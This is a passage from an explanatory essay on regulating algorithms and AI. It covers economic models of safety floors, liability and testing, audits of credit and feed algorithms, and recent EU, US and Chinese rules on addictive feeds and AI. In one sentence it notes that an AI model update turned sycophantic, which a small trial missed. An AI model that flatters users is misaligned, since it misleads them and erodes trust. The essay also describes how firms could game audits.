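In the last row, each firm adds 0.6 at a cost of 0.36 and earns 1.2, so each nets 0.84. Safety and both payoffs are higher than with no regulation. The firms could not reach this result through a promise alone, because once the upstream firm had invested 0.6, the downstream firm would net 0.85 instead of 0.84 by adding only 0.5, leaving the upstream firm with 0.74. The two floors work as a commitment device that lets each firm rely on the other to do its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation of their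 own industry.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with cost curves shaped like those in my example, some floor on the downstream firm backfires whenever both firms receive a share of the revenue. In their simulations, a larger upstream share widened the range of harmful floors. They also simulated 49,686 games in which the firms invest in performance as well as safety. Floors backfired there too, mainly when they were just below the unregulated safety level and fell mostly on the downstream firm. My example fixes the revenue shares, but floors also backfired when the firms could negotiate their shares after learning the rules, which would let a firm hurt by the floor demand better terms.

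The model leaves out the people whom an unsafe product harms, and safety matters in it only because customers pay for it. If customers paid nothing for safety, the firms in this simple version would not invest in it, and a floor could not make matters worse. The warning therefore applies least to harms that users do not notice or that fall on others, such as hostile posts. The model also has no rival firms, treats safety as a single number that each firm can add to, and assumes perfect enforcement. An AI model developer with many customers might keep investing in safety for the sake of those in unregulated markets.

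### Liability and testing

A regulator could make companies pay for any harm they cause instead of setting a safety level. Guerreiro and colleagues examine this in a model where nobody knows in advance how harmful a new system will be. The developer can release it to everyone or test it first on a limited number of users, and can withdraw it later. If the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, full liability for harm to others leads the developer to make the socially best choices.

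Liability can fail when developers are more optimistic than the regulator. Suppose a company would earn 10 from releasing an assistant that might cause harm of 150. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 10%, for an expected loss of 15. The company puts it at 5%, for an expected loss of 7.5. Even if it must pay for all the harm, the company expects to gain 2.5, so it releases a product that the regulator expects to cost society 5.

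Limited liability makes this worse, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If this company could pay at most 20, a 10% chance of disaster would cost it only 2 on average, even if it agreed with the regulator about the odds. Liability is therefore weakest against rare, very large losses. Compulsory insurance could help in principle, but Guerreiro and colleagues point out that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies.

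The regulator could instead charge developers in advance, based on the harm it expects. In the model, a simple charge like this can lead developers to make the right final decision to release or withdraw, but they generally still choose the wrong test size. An optimistic developer expects the test to go well and lead to a profitable release, so it tests on too many people. To correct this, the charge would have to depend on what the developer believes, but developers could then lower their bills by pretending to be pessimistic.

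When the risk is uncertain enough, the best policy in the model is for the regulator to cap how many people can use the system during a test, then use the results to approve a full release or order a withdrawal. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model wants at least as many users as the cap allows. The policy also works when liability is limited, and when users overlook harm to themselves, as they might with a feed that keeps them wanting more. Regulation is needed even more when users overlook the harm, because they will pay full price for the product.

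An earlier version with the same title, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), concluded that testing or approval alone was not enough, and that mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. The change between versions suggests that the ranking of these policies depends on fairly small details of the model. Using both testing and liability seems sensible, since liability also covers harm that appears only after approval.

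Another reason for caution is that the model measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so it is built on the assumption that the regulator is right and the developers are too optimistic. A regulator who was too pessimistic would keep useful products off the market. A test also helps only if it measures the right thing, and the small trial of the GPT-4o update made a sycophantic model look like an improvement. If a developer cannot reverse a release, there is nothing to gain from learning afterwards, so the regulator should decide at the start whether the expected benefits exceed the expected harm. Some developers already limit early releases voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before releasing it more widely.

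### New entrants

Safety rules can also change which companies survive. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes how they can help new companies compete when an established company has to meet a stricter safety limit than a new one. People often worry about the opposite effect, that safety rules protect large firms, which can afford the lawyers and the testing.

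In their model, each company trains on some examples labelled with the most useful answer and others labelled with the safest. The two answers sometimes differ, so the trained model is a compromise. A strict safety limit forces the established company to use more of the safety examples, which makes its model less useful however much data it has. A new company with a looser limit can train mostly for usefulness, so it can match the established company's performance with a finite amount of data, even if the established company has an unlimited amount.

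Jagadeesan and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect using an estimate of how fast language models improve with data. When the established company has little data, a new company with no safety limit needs about as much as its rival. In a middle range, if the established company collects ten times as much data, the new one needs only about 5.6 times as much. Beyond that range, the amount it needs stops growing. The new company's advantage is smaller when safe answers are usually also useful.

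The advantage also shrinks quickly if the new company has to meet a safety limit of its own. The size of the advantage depends on the performance gap that the two limits would create if both companies had unlimited data. Halving this gap multiplies the data the new company needs by about 8 at first, and by about 15 once the gap is small. With identical limits, a new company could never catch up with a rival that had unlimited data.

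A regulator who wants more competition therefore has a reason to be more lenient with small companies, but Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that this can lead to a race to the bottom on safety. The new company attracts users because its model is less safe. Their analysis covers only the number of examples each company needs and leaves out the cost of compliance, which could still favour large firms. It also uses linear regression, a simple statistical method, rather than a real language model.

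One compromise is to tighten the limit as a company grows, since a fault usually does less damage in a product with a thousand users than in one with a hundred million. Another, which would spare small firms that adapt general models, is to regulate only the model's developer. In Laufer and colleagues' game, a floor of 0.6 on the developer, the upstream firm, still raises safety from 1.0 to 1.1, and the downstream firm earns more than before. Regulating only the developer is safer in that game than imposing a weak floor only on the small firms.

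## What a regulator needs to see: disclosure, audits and tests

Floors and limits work only if the regulator can tell whether a company has met them. The company usually knows more than the regulator about how its model works, what data went into it and why its engineers built it that way. Suppose a lender approves a smaller share of minority applicants than of others. A regulator who sees only the approvals cannot tell whether the lender is prejudiced or is using facts about income and past debts that predict default and differ between the groups.

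### Full disclosure

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, model this problem for decisions such as hiring. Each firm has a fixed number of jobs to fill. Some firms are prejudiced, meaning they value the output of workers from a disadvantaged group less than the same output from anyone else. The regulator can decide only which facts about applicants firms may use. It doesn't know which firms are prejudiced or which facts predict good work.

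Suppose a prejudiced firm values a disadvantaged worker's output at half its true value. The regulator bans the firm from using group membership in hiring but lets it use addresses. In the north of the city, 20% of applicants belong to the disadvantaged group, and in the south 80% do. Test scores predict output, and addresses add nothing to the prediction. If a southern applicant's score predicts an output of 10, the firm values that applicant at 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6. It values a northern applicant with a predicted output of 8 at 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2, so it hires the northerner even though the southerner would probably produce more.

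The regulator could ban addresses too. But at a courier company, an address might help predict who will do well, and a ban would make hiring less accurate. Each extra fact that firms are allowed to use can improve their predictions, but it also gives prejudiced firms another way to screen people out. Rambachan and colleagues call this the flexibility tradeoff. If firms decide without algorithms, and prejudice is strong enough to change whom they hire, even the regulator's best rule leaves some discrimination in place.

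The regulator can do much better if firms use algorithms and must disclose their training data, their training procedure and the rule that turns predictions into decisions. It can then check whether addresses help predict output among people with the same test score. In the model, the best policy is to let each firm use every fact that helps predict the outcome, but not group membership or facts that predict nothing. Prejudiced firms then hire the same people as unprejudiced firms with the same data and number of jobs, so discrimination in this sense falls to zero. Disclosing the decision rule alone has no such benefit, because the regulator would see that a firm uses addresses but not whether they help predict output.

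The result assumes that facts predicting lower output are also more common in the disadvantaged group. Suppose instead that southerners really produced 10 and northerners 8, and that nothing predicted output better than an address. The regulator would allow addresses, and the prejudiced firm would still prefer northerners, by 7.2 to 6. The result also assumes that firms follow the rules in good faith and that the regulator has enough data to learn exactly what predicts the outcome.

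The regulator in the model wants only to remove the effects of prejudice. If disadvantaged applicants have lower test scores because they went to worse schools, an unprejudiced firm will hire fewer of them, which does not count as discrimination in the model. A planner who gave these applicants a larger welfare weight would want to go further.

Perhaps the most demanding assumption is that everyone agrees on the outcome the algorithm should predict. Rambachan and colleagues cite a healthcare algorithm, studied by Obermeyer and co-authors, that produced large racial disparities because its makers had trained it to predict the cost of patients' care instead of their health. An auditor who accepted cost as the right outcome could approve every input and miss the problem.

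### When the regulator sees only a summary

Even with full disclosure, a regulator may not be able to make sense of what it receives. A credit-scoring model can combine more than 500 facts about each applicant, and its own engineers may struggle to describe how. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, therefore study a regulator that sees only a simple summary of a lender's model. The summary is a linear regression that approximates the model's scores using a few variables. The regulator can dictate the coefficients in this regression, and the lender chooses the rest. The lender's final model is then

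$$\text{score}(x) = x_S'\beta + r(x),$$

where $x_S$ is the set of variables in the summary, $\beta$ is the set of coefficients the regulator demands, and $r(x)$ is the part of the lender's preferred model that the summary does not capture.

The regulator could instead require a model simple enough to inspect in full. This removes $r(x)$ and any misconduct hidden in it, but also any accuracy it added. Blattner and colleagues prove that the better policy depends on two losses. With a simple model, the loss comes from the parts of the regulator's ideal model that a few variables cannot capture. With an audited complex model, it comes from the parts of the regulator's disagreement with the lender that the audit's summary cannot capture. If these losses are 10 and 2, for example, the audited complex model is better. Simple models are better only when the disagreement is large or hard to summarise.

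Making a model simpler can even create a conflict. Suppose a company sells a hospital a model that predicts heart disease. The company cares about accuracy for patients in general, and the hospital cares about its own patients, who are older. If the model is flexible enough to make the best prediction for each kind of patient, both want it to do so. If it can use only a few variables, it may have to give up accuracy for some patients to gain it for others, and the company and the hospital will disagree about whom to favour.

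An audit of a complex model has to examine the right variables, though. Many tools for explaining models identify the variables that explain most of the variation in the scores. Suppose an employer worries that a hiring model puts women at a disadvantage. College degrees may explain most of the variation in scores, while gaps in employment matter less overall but are more common among women. A summary based on degrees would leave the hiring manager free to penalise employment gaps heavily, so a targeted audit would include those gaps. Blattner and colleagues prove that the best variables to audit are the ones that best predict where the overseer and the model's designer disagree. If the concern is a difference between groups, those are the variables that best predict group membership.

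The researchers tried this on about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained models to predict repayment over two years and inferred minority status from names and addresses. The regulator in this exercise wants accurate scores but also a smaller gap in predicted repayment between majority and minority applicants. The summaries and the simple models use five variables each, and the lender approves anyone with a predicted chance of repayment of at least 85%. These are the results from the 2023 version of the paper:

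| Model | Approval gap, in points | Gap in predicted repayment, in points | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.55 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.87 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.79 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

With the targeted summary, the approval gap almost disappeared, and the scores were more accurate than those of either simple model. Targeting had less effect on the gap in the scores themselves, which was 4.0 points instead of 4.6. The regulator's own simple model had a slightly smaller gap still, but it was the least accurate of the five.

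A regression with five variables is also easy to outperform. In an earlier version of the paper, Blattner and colleagues compared a regression on 20 variables with a neural network on 50, and the network was only 5% better on a standard measure of how well a model ranks borrowers. Requiring a transparent model may therefore reduce accuracy only modestly if the regulator allows somewhat more variables.

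In a second exercise, the regulator cared only about how well the scores work in a recession. The targeted audit cut the complex model's error in a recession from 0.178 to 0.156, compared with 0.175 for the simple model the regulator prefers. But it raised the error in good times from 0.093 to 0.125, compared with 0.104 for the simple model the lender would choose. The lender gives recessions only a fifth of the weight, so it would be better off with its own simple model than with the audited complex one, even though the audit works well for the regulator.

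The regulator also has to know which coefficients to demand. In these exercises, they came from training the regulator's ideal model on the same credit data. A real regulator would need similar data and would have to know what kind of misconduct to look for.

### Testing whether a fairer algorithm exists

When an audit finds a disparity, the company may reply that removing it would make the algorithm less accurate. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, propose a statistical test of that reply. The analyst starts by supposing that the company is right, and that no permitted algorithm is both fairer and more accurate for each group. The analyst then looks for evidence against this in five steps:

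1. Split the company's records at random into two parts, such as two halves.
2. Use one part to train an alternative algorithm, by almost any method.
3. Run both algorithms on the other part. Compare their accuracy for each of the two groups, and the disparity between the groups. For each of these three comparisons, calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing an improvement at least this large by chance if there were really none. Keep the largest p-value, so that the alternative has to do better on all three.
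4. Repeat the process with new random splits.
5. Take the median of the resulting p-values, and reject the company's claim if it is below 0.025.

Training and testing should use separate records because an algorithm can look good on its training data by fitting chance patterns in it. The threshold in the last step is 2.5%, half the usual 5%, because the median combines several tests.

The researchers applied the test to the healthcare algorithm that predicted costs. A hospital used the algorithm to automatically enrol the 3% of patients with the highest risk scores in a programme of intensive care management. The data covered 43,202 White and 5,582 Black patients. The researchers measured accuracy by how many chronic illnesses the enrolled patients had in the following year, since the programme is meant for the sickest people. The disparity was the difference in this number between Black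 and White patients.

Over seven splits, the Black patients whom the hospital's algorithm enrolled averaged 6.5 chronic illnesses and the White patients 5.1, so Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. An alternative algorithm trained to predict illnesses chose sicker patients in both groups, with averages of 7.6 for Black patients and 7.4 for White patients. This cut the disparity from 1.4 to under 0.3. The median p-value was 0.0001. Further tests gave strong evidence that the hospital could cut the disparity by 64% with no loss of accuracy for either group.

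But when the researchers measured accuracy by patients' expected medical costs, they could not show that improvement was possible. A hospital that said it wanted to find its most expensive patients could therefore still defend its algorithm. The test cannot show whether that aim is acceptable, so the regulator has to decide which outcome counts before anyone runs the test.

Failing to find a better algorithm is also only weak evidence that none exists. The analyst may have had too few records or trained a poor alternative. But if the test does find an improvement, even a crude alternative is enough to prove the company wrong.

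### Comparing feeds

A regulator of a social media feed may have no access to the model or the users' data. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, propose an audit that needs neither. The auditor gives the algorithm made-up users and examines the feeds it produces for them.

The method suits rules that require a platform to treat two kinds of user alike. For example, a regulator might say that medical advice about COVID-19 should not depend on a user's politics. The auditor invents a left-leaning and a right-leaning user, collects the articles that each would see, and tests whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

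Suppose the auditor scores each article from −10 (strongly against vaccination) to 10 (strongly in favour). The average scores in the two feeds are $\mu$ and $\mu'$, the standard deviation within each feed is $\sigma$, and each feed has $m$ articles. In this simple case, the platform fails if

$$\frac{(\mu-\mu')^2}{\sigma^2} \ \ge\ \frac{2}{m}\times 3.84.$$

With 3.84, a platform that treats both users alike has a 5% chance of failing. The auditor can choose a different error rate by changing this number. With 50 articles in each feed, the right-hand side is about 0.15. If the averages are 2 points apart and the standard deviation is 4, the left-hand side is 0.25, so the platform fails.

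The algorithm can influence people's decisions, such as whether to get vaccinated, only through what it shows them. If nobody can tell two feeds apart by examining them, then nobody can work out from people's decisions which feed they saw. Cen and Shah use this to show that if an algorithm passes the audit and the feeds are long, the two feeds being compared will have similar effects on users' decisions. The auditor doesn't need to know anything about how real users decide.

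The audit's cost to the platform is the reward from its best feed minus the reward from its best feed that passes. This cost can be zero if the platform has enough content to choose from and can vary a feature of the feed that does not affect its reward. In the example, if the averages stay 2 points apart but the standard deviation rises to 6, the left-hand side falls to 0.11 and the platform passes. A platform whose revenue depended on the average slant of the articles, but not on their variety, could add articles from both sides without losing revenue.

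Cen and Shah see this as an advantage, since the audit encourages platforms to show people a wider range of views. But the result is purely theoretical, and variety probably affects engagement on many platforms. In the model of popular and niche items, for example, most users engaged less when a niche item replaced a popular one.

An audit that compares users misses harm that falls on all of them equally. A feed full of videos that are hard to stop watching would pass as long as everyone got the same ones. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) proposes comparing each user's feed with a baseline feed, and finds that this doesn't necessarily hurt the platform's performance. If the baseline were a plain list of recent posts, the auditor could see how much the ranking changed what the user saw, but not whether the user was better off.

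### Passing an audit without changing conduct

The platform that passed by adding variety still showed its two users articles that were 2 points apart on average. Some regulators might accept this, since both users now see a mixture of views. A regulator that cares about the average could collect a larger sample. With 500 articles in each feed, the right-hand side of the test falls to about 0.015, and the platform would need a standard deviation above 16 to pass, which is impossible on a scale from −10 to 10.

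Lenders can similarly use the part of a model that the summary leaves out. In the earlier version of their paper, Blattner and colleagues simulated a lender that builds the most distorted neural network that still passes the audit. A general summary reduced the disparity between groups by more than 40% compared with no audit, and a targeted one brought it close to the level the regulator preferred. But if the lender can distort the model in more ways than the summary can measure, some distortion will remain.

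A platform could also recognise an auditor's made-up users and give them a better feed than real people get. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) describes audits that the auditor repeats over time and that still work if the platform changes its algorithm. Repetition makes it harder for a platform to clean up its feed for one inspection, but it would not catch a platform that recognises the auditor every time. The auditor should therefore also check the results against feeds that real users agree to share.

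An analyst can cheat too, for example by rerunning a test until the result goes against the company. With a single split of the data and a 5% threshold, 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of producing at least one false finding. This is one reason Auerbach and colleagues take the median over several splits. If each attempt used seven independent splits, the chance of a false finding in 20 attempts would be about 0.03%. The protection is weaker in practice because splits of the same records are not independent. Still, they prove that with enough splits their method is harder to manipulate than a single split.

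A company that tests its own algorithm has an incentive to train a poor alternative, because the comparison can then give a reassuring result. It would make sense to let the regulator or outside researchers supply alternatives as well.

Regulators could also fine lenders for bad results, such as heavy loan losses or unequal approvals, even if their models passed the audit. Fines would make hidden distortions more costly, but a careful lender could also be fined for losses caused by a recession. Blattner and colleagues warn that a lender afraid of such fines may turn away all risky applicants, including many who would have repaid. They suggest that when results are available, the best policy would combine fines with checks on the model before the lender uses it.

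## What current law requires of feeds and AI models

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 European Union law, requires the largest platforms to study the harm their systems may do, take steps to reduce it and undergo audits. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The law sets no minimum level of welfare for users. Each platform identifies the risks its own service creates and decides how to address them, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, judges whether it has done enough.

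### The duties in the Digital Services Act

Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires these platforms to assess the "systemic risks" from their design, their algorithms or the way people use them. They must do this every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to users' physical and mental well-being and to fundamental rights such as privacy and free expression.

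Article 35 of the Digital Services Act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks a platform finds. The article's list of possible measures, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 35 DSA*, begins with changes to a service's design or features. The Commission can therefore object to a feed even if every post in it is legal.

According to the law firm Freshfields, other articles require platforms to disclose the main parameters of their rankings. They also require the largest platforms to give regulators and approved researchers access to data, and to offer a version of each feed that does not rely on profiling (using personal data to predict what someone is like or wants).

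Disclosure probably helps users least. A platform that ranks videos by how long it expects people to watch can comply by saying so in its terms and conditions. Users then know what the reward is, but not whether a feed built around it leaves them better off. The feed without profiling helps only people who choose it, and the 2023 experiment on X suggests that switching to it may not reverse some earlier effects on their political views.

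Audits look more useful. Independent auditors examine the largest platforms every year, and the EU's audit rules, reproduced by Eurlexa, allow their tests to include experiments and checks of algorithmic systems. An auditor could test a feed with made-up users, as Cen and Shah propose, but would still need something to compare the results with. If a tenth of the videos shown to a made-up 14-year-old are about dieting, Articles 34 and 35 do not settle whether that is too many.

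### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission issued three preliminary findings in 2026 about how feeds affect users. A preliminary finding is an accusation, and the accused company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether the company broke the law.

| Date | Service | What the Commission objects to | Changes it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, highly personalised recommendations | Infinite scroll disabled over time, effective breaks (including at night), an adapted recommender system |
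| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | The same features | Autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, effective breaks, a less engagement-oriented recommender system |
| 6 November | TikTok's "For You" feed | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos that can harm users through repetition | Changes to the feed |

According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) makes a similar complaint about Meta, which owns both services. In each case, the Commission objects to the company's risk assessment as well as the design.

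The Commission believes that a constant supply of new content puts users into "autopilot mode", which resembles the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Turning off autoplay and infinite scroll would give the reflective self a chance to step in between videos. If these features are only off by default, people who like them can switch them back on, which avoids some of the harm that compulsory breaks can do to people who are watching by choice. However, users can also switch them back on impulsively.

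TikTok and Meta already offer tools for limiting screen time, but the Commission thinks they achieve little because users can easily dismiss them. This is plausible because most people could not immediately override the limits that cut use by 16% in Allcott and colleagues' experiment.

Only the demand about the recommender system applies to the reward itself, and it is the vaguest. The Commission's announcement does not specify how much less engagement-oriented Meta's system should be, so Meta could reduce the weight on predicted watch time by 1% and claim to have complied.

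The November case is about what a feed learns from its user. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which the more someone interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed recommends. This can hurt someone who is watching videos about sadness, isolation or body image, though for most subjects it is harmless and often welcome. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, cites research by Amnesty International in which a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. According to Loupia (2026), in *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs*, pressing "Not interested" under a weight-loss video may not stop more from appearing.

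TikTok rejects both sets of findings. It called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November it told the news service MLex that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that users have direct control over what they see. Meta has denied similar allegations in American courts.

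None of the three cases appears to have produced a final decision, a fine or binding commitments by early December 2026. The largest possible fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, puts this at about $12 billion for Meta. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for $186 billion in revenue in 2025, which would put its limit at about $11 billion.

The Commission took about seventeen months to go from preliminary findings to a fine in its case against X, according to Julian Morgan's *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). At that pace, it would decide on TikTok's addictive design in mid-2027, on Meta at the end of 2027 and on rabbit holes in spring 2028, before any appeals. A company can end a case sooner by offering commitments that the Commission makes binding. TikTok has settled before, in a 2025 case about its public archive of advertisements,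 according to Reuters.

### What TikTok measures

The rabbit-hole case shows what can go wrong when a company chooses how to measure its own risks. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined TikTok's risk report for 2025. In the report, TikTok acknowledges that its recommendations can narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing of some subjects may harm them even if every video follows its rules. It then puts this risk in a broad category with others, such as dangerous challenges and social comparison, and rates the whole category "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them.

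The main safeguard is a set of models that spread out similar videos. TikTok does not say in the report how much repetition these models allow. It cites removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges as evidence that the remaining risk is only medium. Isola points out that the spreading models deal with videos that do not break the rules, so one cannot tell from the number of removals whether someone is still getting a fifth sad video in a row. TikTok also measures its user controls by how many people adopt them, not by how their feeds change afterwards.

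Better data could still mislead if TikTok reported only averages. Suppose 99% of users see one video about sadness in every hundred, and the other 1% see sixty. The average is about 1.6 in a hundred, which sounds harmless. A regulator worried about rabbit holes would need the figure for the most exposed 1%, and would probably want a separate figure for minors.

### Verdicts and settlements in the United States

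American plaintiffs have challenged some of the same features in court. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively as a child. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports damages of $6 million, half of them punitive, with Meta responsible for 70%. According to Good Morning America, Google said it would appeal and described YouTube as a streaming platform, "not a social media site".

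Six million dollars is very little to either company. But *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits. Two thousand verdicts of this size would cost $12 billion, as much as the largest possible EU fine on Meta. Many of those cases would fail, since each plaintiff has to show that a design harmed a particular person. A verdict like this also leaves the company to decide what, if anything, to change.

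State attorneys general took Meta to trial in Oakland on 18 August, and eight days later Meta settled with 51 of them without admitting wrongdoing. Texas settled separately, and New Mexico and Florida did not join the settlement. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18, including a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide like counts and offer these users a feed without personalisation.

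Unlike the DSA, the settlement sets many numerical requirements. PPC Land (2026) reports that Meta must interrupt teenagers with pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day and give an independent auditor data on how well the pauses work. Any commercial age check Meta uses may misclassify no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults.

These numbers measure time and age, not whether teenagers are better off. An hour and fifty minutes of compulsive scrolling falls within the two-hour limit, but three hours spent happily learning to draw exceeds it. Within the two hours, Meta can still maximise engagement. The settlement doesn't restrict infinite scroll, as Jennifer King of Stanford points out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), and it makes turning off autoplay optional. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta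 Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) objects that the business model stays the same, since Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising and young people's attention is part of what it sells. The payments are unlikely to change that, because the guaranteed instalments come to about $1.17 billion a year for ten years, or roughly 0.5% of Meta's annual advertising revenue at its second-quarter 2026 rate.

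A limit for everyone has an advantage over a personal one, because teenagers who stay on Instagram for their friends miss less if their friends are locked out too. But they could all move to TikTok, much as people spent more time on other sites when a browser extension hid toxic posts from them. The settlement addresses this by tightening Meta's limits if Snap, TikTok and YouTube come under equivalent rules. Meta's limit would then fall to one hour per app and two hours in total, and the night block would lengthen to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. If the rivals also take on comparable payments, the states can receive up to $5 billion more.

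In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors. TikTok has since made a similar deal with Alabama, which gets $116.2 million now and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle. Keller considers TikTok's promises about its product weak compared with Meta's.

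It is too early to know whether any of this helps. Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the pauses and the feed without personalisation, and until about the end of February 2027 for many other changes. The auditor will have access to raw data, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, expects that the states will have to keep the reports confidential, in which case parents and outside researchers may never see the results.

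### State laws on addictive feeds

California has also tried to change the feed itself with SB 976, a 2024 law that forbids platforms from showing minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law defines this roughly as a feed that selects other people's posts using information about the viewer or the viewer's device, with exceptions such as posts from accounts the viewer has asked to see. New York passed a similar law the same year.

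These laws restrict the inputs a ranking can use, whatever its reward is. A feed that used a teenager's history to find suitable mathematics lessons could need consent, while a feed that showed every teenager the most gripping videos in the country might not. Removing personalisation may make rabbit holes less likely, but it also stops the feed from matching people with things they like.

The main legal obstacle to regulating feeds in the US is the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In 2024, the Supreme Court treated a feed that applies a platform's own content standards as the platform's speech. It did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are also speech. In September 2025, a federal appeals court refused to block California's feed restriction as a whole, partly because whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works. A feed that only maximises engagement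 may therefore be easier to regulate than one that applies the platform's own standards.

The same court blocked the part of the California law that hid like counts from minors by default, but Meta's settlement now requires that default. This lends some support to a complaint reported in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) that the states won concessions that would not survive constitutional scrutiny if a law had imposed them. Keller adds that the people affected, including children, have no real opportunity to challenge a private deal. However, Meta agreed to these terms, and a company is free to hide like counts on its own service.

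### China's rules

China regulated recommendation algorithms earlier and more directly. Rules in force since March 2022 forbid companies to use algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Companies must regularly test their models and results, give users an easy way to switch off personalised recommendations, and let them delete the labels the system has attached to them. Services that can influence public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the regulator. The rules also ban unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits, a practice that American and European laws on feeds do not address.

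The regulator's draft rules of December 2025 on companion chatbots would require providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. They would also forbid providers to design a chatbot with the aim of replacing social contact, controlling users psychologically or making them dependent. The draft comes closer to regulating the reward than most Western rules do, because it covers a chatbot's purpose as well as its features. Compliance with the ban on these aims is hard to verify, however, because a developer can train a model to increase return visits without writing down that dependence is the goal.

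The 2022 rules also require companies to promote "mainstream" values and what the government calls "positive energy". A planner who can correct a feed's reward can also use that power for ends other than users' welfare, and Chinese users have little say in the weights.

### The EU AI Act

Feeds and chatbots also come under the EU's AI Act of 2024. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a way that does such harm. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaches them can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover.

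The Act's ban has a high threshold. The covert persuasion in Salvi and colleagues' experiment worked on many people, but a slightly unsuitable e-book is probably not a significant harm. A chatbot that steers someone in financial distress towards a payday loan looks much closer to what the Act forbids. Ordinary flattery would be hard to bring under the ban, because its harm to any one person is usually small and developers can plausibly say they never intended it. The ban therefore seems suited to the worst cases and leaves most of the gap between approval and welfare unaddressed.

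The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this category if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since 2 August 2026.

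A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can comply and includes harmful manipulation among the risks they should examine. Each developer who follows the code sets its own limit on the risk it will accept, and the Commission checks whether that limit and the tests behind it are reasonable.

### Should the law set a target?

These rules differ considerably in what they require a company to change and in whether anyone can check the result against a numerical standard.

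| Rule | What has to change | Who must show what | Number to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Whatever creates the risk, including design and ranking | The platform reports its risks and measures, and an auditor checks them | None |
| Meta's US settlement | Time limits, notifications, like counts, age checks | Meta gives data to an auditor | Two hours a day, 3% and 10% error rates |
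| California's SB 976 | Use of personal data in minors' feeds | The platform needs a parent's consent | None |
| China's 2022 rules | Algorithms that lead to addiction | The company tests its system and files details | None |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative techniques | The authorities must establish manipulation and likely harm | None |
| AI Act, systemic risk | The model or its safeguards | The developer documents its tests and measures | Set by the developer |

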